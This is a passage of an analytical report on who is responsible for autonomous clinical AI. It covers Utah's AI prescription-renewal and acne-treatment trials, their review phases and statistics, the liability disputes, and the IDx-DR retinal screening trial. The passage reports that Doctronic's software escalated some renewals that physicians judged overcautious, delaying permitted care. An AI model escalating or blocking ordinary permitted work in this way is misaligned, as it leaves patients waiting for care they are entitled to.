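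A hurried signature, however, satisfies neither tracking nor tracing. Suppose a physician approves 200 prescription renewals an hour, or one every 18 seconds. She signs whenever the form says "no side effects", whether or not the patient is well, so tracking fails just as it did without her. If she does not know which questions the form omits, she does not understand the system well enough to satisfy tracing.

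Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that control can come from people far from the decision, such as designers and legislators. They add that changing a system's surroundings can help, as separate lanes could keep driverless cars away from cyclists. A medical equivalent would be to leave blood thinners off the *formulary*, the list of medicines a system may handle, or to require a recent blood count before each renewal. Either measure would probably have protected this woman better than the physician's signature.

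### Blame without control

The signature does, however, affect who gets the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on the nearest human, who had only limited control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

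Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators had no direct indicator of the water level. They inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water, and shut off the remaining backup pumps. Elish accepts that they made the accident worse. But the control room's designers had not given them the information they needed, and the plant's managers had tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

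Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The physician with 18 seconds per renewal is in a similar position. Patients can sue her over what she signs, although the software company chose the questions and her employer set the pace. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that in November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. The policy also calls for legal protection for doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation. These changes would make blame fairer and also spare the AMA's members some lawsuits.

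### Values and consent

Even a perfect forecast of what a drug will do does not settle whether a patient should take it. Suppose, using invented figures, that apixaban prevents three strokes a year and causes two serious bleeds among 100 patients like this woman. If she considers a stroke *s* times as bad as a bleed, the drug is worth taking when 3*s* > 2, or *s* > 2/3. Nearly everyone would take it. If a stomach ulcer raises the number of bleeds from two to 12, *s* has to be more than 4, and sensible people will disagree. The numbers of strokes and bleeds can be estimated from medical data, but only the patient can judge how much worse a stroke would be for her.

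Cost and convenience matter too. Warfarin, an older blood thinner, is usually cheaper than apixaban but requires regular blood tests and some care with diet. A patient who lives far from a clinic may prefer to pay more for apixaban.

Choosing a treatment means weighing side effects, cost and the patient's wishes, and predictions about outcomes do not determine how much each should count. Patients also need to understand the options to consent properly. According to the argument from values, somebody who can discuss the options with the patient should therefore be responsible for the choice. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) assigns this responsibility to physicians, who are to make decisions that reflect "each patient's unique circumstances, preferences, and goals".

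Many renewals, though, involve no new choice. The woman and her doctor compared the options when she started apixaban, and she wants to stay on it. If nothing has changed, making her wait for an appointment may itself go against her wishes. The argument applies much more strongly to first prescriptions than to renewals like hers.

It also gives patients the final say. Software can ask patients what they want, and some people hope it would consider their answers with less prejudice. Amann, Vayena and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, interviewed 34 stroke survivors, relatives and health professionals in Germany and Switzerland. One professional hoped that algorithms would rely less on assumptions about patients who are old or look a certain way. Another thought AI might make care fairer but was unsure that fairer care would always be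 more humane.

An earlier choice applies only while the facts behind it stay the same, and the woman did not know that her bleed had changed them.

### What the form left out

Clinicians sometimes learn important things by accident. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives the example of a patient who comes in for a prescription renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the drug is the cause. A clinician writing for the consultancy Advisory Board (2026) calls intuition "a clinical signal, not noise", recalling moments in intensive care when the data looked stable but instinct suggested otherwise.

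A clinician should be involved before the drug goes out because a safe renewal can depend on facts the patient does not think to report. A clinician may notice those facts anyway, whereas software has only the information it receives. In the woman's case, a doctor might have seen that she was pale. A doctor who heard about the iron tablets might have asked why she was so tired, since slow bleeding can cause both tiredness and a lack of iron.

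In much ordinary care, the doctor has no such opportunity. A telehealth doctor may renew a drug after a short phone call, when they can't see whether the patient is pale, or based on a questionnaire much like the app's. Many practices renew prescriptions in response to a message. The fair comparison for the software is this kind of care, not an unhurried appointment. Software can also include a question about black stools every time a patient on a blood thinner uses it, while a tired doctor may forget to ask.

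The stories about intuition are hard to weigh because clinicians tend to remember the hunches that proved right. Without a count of the false alarms and misses, nobody can tell how much safety hunches add. The argument is a convincing reason to have a clinician talk with or examine the patient, but it offers almost no support for having a doctor approve a completed form.

### When requiring a clinician costs lives

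All these arguments assume that a clinician's involvement makes care better, or at least no worse. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They say that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who tries to correct it will probably make the results worse. Emanuel expects doctors to make more mistakes when they overrule AI, according to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026).

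Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let *e* be the share of renewals that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewing doctor corrects, and *f* the share of the software's correct decisions that the doctor wrongly overturns. The error rate with review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and review lowers the number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Suppose the software gets 1% of renewals wrong and the doctor corrects half of those. Review then adds errors overall if the doctor overturns more than about 0.5% of the correct decisions. As software improves, fewer errors remain to be corrected, and the doctor has to interfere more and more rarely to do any good.

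This calculation counts all errors equally, which favours the machine. A doctor who delays an appropriate prescription renewal to make a phone call may hold it up by a day, whereas one who notices a bleed may save a life. Review could therefore increase the number of errors and still reduce the harm.

The essay's evidence also fits some decisions better than others. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (*BMJ Digital Health & AI*, 2026) agrees that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning, but likens the tests to licensing exams, which do not cover the breadth of practice. An exam question about the woman on apixaban would mention her black stools. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with quality improvement, a field that distinguishes following the right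 process, such as prescribing according to a guideline, from achieving better outcomes for patients.

The case for letting a machine decide is strongest where patients would otherwise get no care. Matthias considered having a human expert verify every diagnosis from the cancer program, but pointed out that this would defeat its purpose, since it was meant for places with no expert. Margaret Busse, who runs Utah's commerce department, argues more modestly that automatic prescription renewals could lower costs and relieve clinicians, who are especially stretched in rural areas.

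Under the invented figures for apixaban, 1,000 patients who went without the drug for a year because no clinician was available to renew it would have about 30 more strokes and 20 fewer serious bleeds. For anyone who considers a stroke at least as bad as a serious bleed, this is a net harm. Nobody would answer for those strokes, because nobody decided to withhold the drug, and they would not make the news. A rule that requires a clinician can therefore create a responsibility gap of its own.

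The strength of the access argument depends on the alternatives. Longer prescriptions, or pharmacists with the power to renew them, could also prevent gaps in treatment and would keep a human involved. Fairness is also a concern, because Doctronic charges extra for a consultation with a physician, according to Straight Arrow News, and human attention could become something that only better-off patients buy. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues quote the phrase to disagree with it, and if they are right about error rates, AI-only care will be better as well as cheaper.

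### Who holds which view

Delegates of the AMA, the best-known defender of physician control, voted in June 2026 to seek laws requiring that autonomous AI, including AI that prescribes, be part of a physician-led team and work at the direction of the treating physician (Henry, 2026, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). A draft resolution had gone further, proposing model laws against substituting AI for a physician in prescribing and against licensing AI "providers", but the delegates asked only for a study of licensing. In August, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, still insisted that "physicians have to be in the loop" (Axios, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

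In October the AMA published a non-binding framework under which "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", according to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. This leaves room for more autonomy if software performs well. The framework assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, which is close to the tracing condition.

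The AMA represents people who earn part of their living by prescribing, but its members worry about more than income. In its 2026 survey of physicians, 81% used AI in their work and 88% were concerned about losing skills. The physicians ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory steps that would increase their trust in AI.

The World Health Organization, which has no products to sell or fees to protect, lists human autonomy first among the six principles in its 2021 guidance on AI in health and says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. It calls for human supervision at critical points in a system's design and use, which is less strict than requiring a person to sign off on every output.

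Developers and their investors mostly favour more autonomy. Nolan reports that Doctronic's founders hope to move from renewals to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as some antibiotics. Two of the *JAMA* essay's four authors also have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online care company that uses AI, and Vinod Khosla founded the investment firm Khosla Ventures, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. Emanuel is a physician and bioethicist, so not all ethicists take the clinicians' side.

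Mesko (2026), a physician who sells talks and consulting on the future of medicine, takes a middle position in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* Mesko would allow unsupervised prescribing under four conditions: a narrow scope, clinical trials of the prescribing itself, reliable escalation of difficult cases and clear liability. The woman's renewal shows the limits of escalation, since software cannot pass on a problem it has not detected.

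Patients seem to prefer AI as an aid rather than a replacement. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults in December 2022, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. However, more respondents expected AI to reduce medical mistakes than to increase them. In 2025 Busch and colleagues published a survey of almost 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries. Over half viewed AI in healthcare favourably, but about 73% preferred physicians to lead decisions, even if that meant slightly lower accuracy. Both surveys predate the Utah trials, and neither included a choice between a machine and no treatment, so someone about to run out of tablets might answer differently.

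## Utah's trials of AI refills and first prescriptions

Utah lets companies test AI products under a contract called a *regulatory mitigation agreement*, in which the state agrees not to enforce particular rules for up to 12 months. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to negotiate these contracts, and the agency that regulates the relevant profession must also sign. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI have contracts to renew, or "refill", medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, while Nolla Health's app starts new treatment for acne. In all four trials, physicians begin by approving every prescription and later check fewer of them.

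### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. It signed its contract in October 2025 and started renewing prescriptions around the turn of the year. Suppose a man of 58 takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and has no refills left. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out what happens when he asks the software for more:

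1. He opens a free account and acknowledges a notice that he is dealing with AI. An identity-checking company, such as CLEAR or ID.me, confirms who he is, so that he cannot collect extra supplies through several accounts.
2. He photographs the bottle or an old label. The software matches the name to his identity and reads the drug, dose and instructions. If this fails, he gets an email address for technical support and the process ends.
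3. The software looks up his dispensing record in Surescripts, a network that US pharmacies and prescribers use to exchange prescription information. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it escalates the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
4. The chatbot interviews him about why he takes lisinopril and whether it works. It also covers side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, current symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests he should have had.
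5. The software applies clinical guidelines to his answers and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. It may not change the dose or start a different drug.
6. The renewal goes to his pharmacy with a notice that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

During the first phase of the trial, a physician has to approve the renewal after step 5 and before step 6. The software also escalates a case when the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, and he can ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal cost $4 at launch, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

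The man's own doctor set the goal of the treatment by choosing lisinopril. The software decides only whether the drug still suits him, but that is also a clinical judgement. His kidney function may have worsened since the last prescription, or he may have developed the dry cough that lisinopril often causes.

### Which drugs, and how review shrinks

The formulary attached to the contract lists 192 drugs. Some, such as vitamin E and the hay fever tablet loratadine, carry little risk. Others, including antidepressants, the steroid prednisone and the blood thinner apixaban, can do serious harm if a patient's condition has changed. The list excludes controlled drugs (such as opioids and the usual stimulants for ADHD), short courses of antibiotics, and all drugs that patients inject, including insulin.

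Under the 2025 contract, a physician would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would check every renewal after the software had sent it. After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. If 20 prescriptions had the same fault, the chance of checking at least one of them would be about 64% at the 5% rate and 88% at the 10% rate.

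The state has since made the first phase longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the trial originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move. In January, Becker's had already reported a separate threshold for each class of medicine, so the amendment may have formalised what the parties intended from the start.

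This change matters because patients request some drugs far more often than others. Under the original rule, a few months of renewals for blood pressure tablets and statins could have used up the 250 reviews, and physicians would have stopped reviewing blood thinner renewals in advance after checking hardly any. The formulary sorts its drugs into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians must review 2,250 renewals before the whole list leaves the first phase. But the drugs within a group still share one count. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so approving 200 aspirin renewals would bring apixaban most of the way to automatic renewal.

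### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the trial's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious.

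| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal and the physician agreed | 655 |
| Software recommended renewal but the physician wanted more information | 65 |
| Software escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| Software escalated and the physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

Without prior review, the 65 renewals in the second row would have gone to the pharmacy. Doctronic passed such cases to a second physician, who usually thought the first had not needed the extra information, so the renewals weren't necessarily mistakes. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither physician would have approved on the information available.

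The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor, however, because a second physician apparently reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the software. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second physician had also reviewed the 655 agreed renewals and questioned 5% of them, there would have been about 33 more doubtful cases. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

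In slides for the medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that physician reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. This makes the 91% agreement look better, since no system can agree with every doctor when doctors disagree. It also makes agreement a less precise measure of quality, because a disagreement may depend on which doctor reviewed the case.

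The state welcomed the overcautious escalations and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, a physician, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some of the 87 patients per 1,000 an unnecessary wait, but the software might also approve some cases it now correctly escalates. The company must supply a physician for every escalation, so the state has good reason to check any such change itself.

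### Why agreement is not safety

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on information the software had collected. If the interview missed something, the physician would usually miss it too, and the two would agree on a wrong decision. The woman on apixaban who did not mention her black stools would have counted as a success in these figures. A physician who sees the software's recommendation first may also lean towards it. An agreement rate also gives equal weight to an unnecessary blood test and a missed bleed.

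About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company graded disagreements between the software and physicians on a published risk scale and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers found some weaknesses that someone deliberately misusing the system might exploit, but the state considered harm to typical users unlikely.

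These reports are reassuring, but physicians were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The reports also depend on patients and doctors noticing and reporting harm from a renewal.

Even a perfect record over 250 cases would prove less than it seems to. Let *p* be the chance that the software makes a serious error in any one renewal. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious error in 250 renewals is

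(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 renewals. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the *rule of three*, which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event.

The true rate may be far lower than 1.2%, or even zero. But if it were 1.2%, 10,000 automatic renewals would include about 120 serious errors. Another 1,000 cases, as in the second phase, would lower the limit to 3/1,250, or 0.24%, if none had a serious error. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error.

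The limit for a single drug can be much higher. If apixaban accounted for only 20 of the 250 renewals in its group, finding no serious errors in those 20 would still be compatible with a serious error rate of up to 14%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error, which they cannot do if the crucial fact never came up in the interview.

### The medical board's objection

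In a letter dated 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing a medicine without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The members also complained that they heard of the agreement only after the service went live.

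The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It considered the trial already safe and up to the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. It pointed out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. It also suggested that board members had bypassed the state's open-meetings law by writing their letter outside a public meeting.

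This reply's main argument applied only to the first phase, but the board was worried about renewals without any clinical assessment. In May, Public Citizen made the same objection to the later phases, when human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group.

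Doctronic's proposal is inconsistent about whether a renewal is a clinical decision. It calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" that a company can safely automate, but it also promises an interview that follows the reasoning a physician would use. If renewals were purely administrative, checking the patient's name and the date of the last prescription would be enough.

### What a dispensing record leaves out

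Some critics wanted the software to consult the patient's full medical record as well as the pharmacy record. The state considered this in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May. A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient has collected. It does not reliably show:

- laboratory results, such as kidney function, or trends in blood pressure;
- new diagnoses or a pregnancy;
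- allergic reactions that a doctor recorded after a single dose;
- notes from a hospital or specialist who stopped the drug or changed the dose.

For example, a psychiatrist might diagnose bipolar disorder in a woman who takes the antidepressant sertraline. Antidepressants can trigger mania in people with this disorder. Her dispensing record would still show only regular supplies of sertraline, so the software would not have the diagnosis unless she mentioned it.

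The office answered that doctors also often renew drugs with little information, and that Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, usually for 30 days. It conceded that these comparisons were not a complete defence. A pharmacist talks to the patient and may have known them for years, and a doctor in an emergency department can examine them. The missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which is what most of Doctronic's renewals are for.

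The office considered three options. The strictest would have allowed a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. The loosest would have changed nothing. The office recommended the middle option, in which Doctronic encourages patients to share their record or book the free appointment, and asks those who decline both why. It argued that a strict rule would shut out many patients, since by one estimate about 22% of Utah adults had no primary care provider. But the strict rule would have excluded people without a provider only if they also declined the free appointment.

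The office also argued that the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it recommended tests for four drugs on the formulary. It wanted current laboratory results on file before the software could release apixaban or two similar drugs, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure.

The proposed rules for individual drugs were stricter than the rule for records. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would be removed from the list. Before each refill of a blood thinner, the software would ask about signs of bleeding, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen and any planned operations, and a single "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a physician at around 90 days, and a physician would then review the case twice a year.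 The software would have directly asked the woman on apixaban about black stools, which might have prevented her collapse. For long-term prednisone, the office wanted patients to see a physician after 60 days and every quarter after that.

The state has since removed flecainide from the formulary, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. Its slides for the board also mention clearer procedures for certain drugs and better requirements for medical records, but give no details.

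The office weighed these risks against the harm from patients not taking their medicines, which may contribute to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cases where patients cannot afford the drug. The office acknowledged in its early status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because the trial would measure most of them only in later phases.

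### Accountability and scope creep

Mello (2026), a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised two further concerns in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about how far Doctronic would be accountable if a prescribing error injured a patient. She also warned of *scope creep*, in which a company significantly changes a system after the authorities have accepted it, without the same scrutiny.

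The first concern was justified. The contract preserved patients' right to sue Doctronic, but the AI office found a clause in the company's terms of service stating that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from both the denial and the cap, since the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement when it renewed prescriptions. The state's slides list changes to the terms among the improvements to the trial.

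The state included this protection in Nolla's contract from the start. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company's terms may not exclude or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and the state reviews those terms before launch.

Scope creep is harder to prevent with a contract clause because the companies openly plan to expand. Pavelle hopes to add some injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. The contract requires the state's written approval for any change to the protocol and bars the software from renewing anything outside the formulary. But a company might also change the underlying model or how readily the software escalates cases, and neither change would appear in a list of drugs. The results from the first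 250 renewals would then only partly apply to the system in use.

### Why a physician's name stays on the prescription

Once prior review ends, the software can issue a prescription that no physician has read. The prescription still goes to the pharmacy under the licence and national identification number of a physician who works for the company and serves as prescriber of record.

The AI office's reasons are that somebody licensed should be accountable for every order and that pharmacists need a professional they can contact. Having a licensed person's name on the prescription also helps it fit laws that recognise only human prescribers. The office says that the physician approves each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". Such a protocol is similar to a hospital standing order, in which a doctor authorises nurses to give a certain drug to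 any patient who meets written criteria, except that in Utah software applies the criteria.

Utah requires a licensed prescriber's name on these prescriptions, but its contract with Doctronic suspends some of the professional rules that normally come with that role. The state promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. Without that promise, physicians who put their names to prescriptions for patients they have never assessed could be committing unprofessional conduct.

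The state's promise does not protect the physician from a lawsuit by the patient. Companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or set aside their own money for claims, so an injured patient should be able to sue someone who can pay. It is less clear how a court would judge a named physician who had no real control over the result.

### Nolla's acne app

Nolla Health's acne app, which launched in October 2026, diagnoses patients and chooses their first treatment. This gives it more autonomy in clinical judgement than an AI that renews prescriptions, because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient. If the app mistakes rosacea, which can look like acne, for acne, there is no earlier diagnosis to check against.

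The state therefore started with acne, where errors do limited damage. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told KPCW that acne is very common and comparatively low-risk (*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The app may prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe tablets, hormonal treatments or isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

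*Hard stops* limit which patients the app may treat. These are fixed rules that block a prescription or pass the case to a physician, however confident the software is in its assessment. They apply to anyone who:

- is under 18;
- is pregnant or breastfeeding;
- has severe acne, meaning a score above 3.5 on a standard severity scale;
- has organ damage or another reason to avoid the drug.

Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds patients with a weakened immune system to the list. A fixed rule is predictable, but it works only if the software has the right facts, so a woman who does not know she is pregnant will pass the check.

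Patients pay about $5 a month, and the app checks on their progress every week. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says patients who don't improve move to a clinician. The weekly check-ins could catch a wrong diagnosis within weeks, but Doctronic has no similar opportunity with a 90-day renewal.

For the first 100 patients, two Utah physicians must independently approve each prescription before it goes out. Using two reviewers adds caution and also shows how often doctors disagree about the same patient's face. To move on to later review, the software must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time and must not have missed any hard stops.

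Nolla reported more than 96% agreement with doctors in its internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. That is only just above the 95% threshold, and 100 patients are too few to measure such a small difference reliably. If the software's true agreement rate were 96%, it would have about a one-in-five chance of falling below 95% over 100 patients, and if the true rate were only 92%, it would have an 18% chance of passing. The state's FAQ refers to performance "across hundreds of cases", which would make the test more reliable but doesn't match a first stage of 100 patients.

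The hard-stop requirement has a similar weakness, because only patients who should trigger a hard stop can show whether it works. If the first 100 patients included ten of them and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing up to about 26% of such patients.

Nolla must report severe adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Any such event suspends automatic prescribing, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Patients can request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any time.

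### Legion Health and August AI

Legion Health's software renews psychiatric medicines, mainly antidepressants. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it may not handle antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives. It must escalate the case at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or a pregnancy.

August AI won approval in October 2026 to renew long-term medicines for adults whose condition is stable. Its software checks requests against Surescripts and screens for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Clinicians at first review refills before they are issued, then move to reviewing them afterwards in later phases.

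| Trial | Prior review | Later review of every case | Sampling | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 renewals in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the 2025 contract |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients, by two physicians | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

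Legion's standard allows at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. Doctronic's early result of 91% would have failed that standard if measured the same way, and so would the more generous figure of 97%. But Legion's software does a narrower job, and the thresholds are strictly comparable only if both companies count disagreements the same way, for example when a physician only asks for another test.

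### Developments since October 2026

On 5 October the state announced the agreements with Nolla and August AI, and a third with Expect Fitness, whose software drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, signed framework agreements for future trials. Outside evaluators will examine new proposals before approval. The state had earlier told the medical board that about 40 more proposals were waiting.

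Doctronic's original term ended in late October, and the trial could continue only if the AI office decided to allow it. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic described the trial as still running under an agreement with the state, so the office has probably extended it. It is less clear whether any group of medicines no longer needs prior review. Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership, and the five-month results all come from that phase.

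Under the draft law that Utah's AI office published on 24 November, checking a sample of outputs would not count as "meaningful review", nor would checking every output afterwards. The draft also excludes approval by a clinician who has too many cases, too little time or too little information to judge each one. The later phases of all these prescribing trials would therefore count as operating without meaningful review, and could continue only under a temporary agreement with the state.

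The draft would also make it less important whose name is on the prescription. When software acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, the company and anyone with the practical ability to configure the system or switch it off could all face malpractice claims as providers. An injured patient could recover the full damages from any one of them.

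## Retinal screening software that diagnoses without a doctor

Utah's prescribing software depends on temporary agreements with the state, but eye-screening software has had ordinary federal permission to diagnose patients without a doctor since April 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR. The software detects *diabetic retinopathy*, the damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had eye examinations as often as they should, as Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues noted in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Patients can have the IDx-DR test at the clinic where they already go for their diabetes. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore, the name its staff use in AdvaMed's *The Insight Series* (2026).

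### From photograph to result

Suppose a woman of 55 with type 2 diabetes visits her family doctor for a routine check. An assistant with four hours' training and no experience of eye photography takes two pictures of each retina. One is centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. The assistant uploads all four, and a first algorithm checks their focus, exposure and field of view. If the quality is too poor, the assistant retakes them. In the trial that led to the authorisation, operators who failed three times widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and then had three more attempts.

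A second algorithm looks for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and combines them into a single answer within seconds. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the answer is either "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or "negative for more than mild diabetic retinopathy; rescreen in 12 months". "More than mild" means level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or swelling in the central retina, in at least one eye.

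If the pictures are still too poor after the eye drops, the software gives no result, and the patient should see an eye specialist. A cataract or serious retinopathy may have caused the poor pictures, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces.

The family doctor decides whether to order the test, receives the result, advises the patient, and can refer her to a specialist even if the result is negative. But nobody has to look at the retinal images, so the software makes a clinical judgement autonomously, although only on one yes-or-no question.

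### The trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices in 2017. None had symptoms or an earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. After practice staff ran the software, a certified photographer took a second set of pictures with a different camera. These covered more than twice as much of the retina, in stereo, and included a scan of its thickness. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without knowing the software's results, and their grades served as the reference standard.

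The company paid for the trial, and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it. To limit the company's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial and kept the results from the company until it ended.

Of the 819 people with a complete set of results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) was 90.7%. Both were above the targets agreed with the FDA, 85% and 82.5%, though the margin of error for sensitivity reached down to 81.8%. In earlier studies using the same severity scale, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had an average sensitivity of between 33% and 73%. Those studies involved other patients, so they do not show how much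 better the software would do than a doctor on the same eyes.

### A thousand patients

Partway through the trial, the researchers began targeting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Of the 500 participants who joined without this targeting, 97 (19.4%) had more than mild retinopathy. Suppose, then, that a group of clinics screens 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have more than mild retinopathy, and that every patient's images are usable.

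| | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers the patient | 174 | 74 | 248 |
| Software advises rescreening in 12 months | 26 | 726 | 752 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

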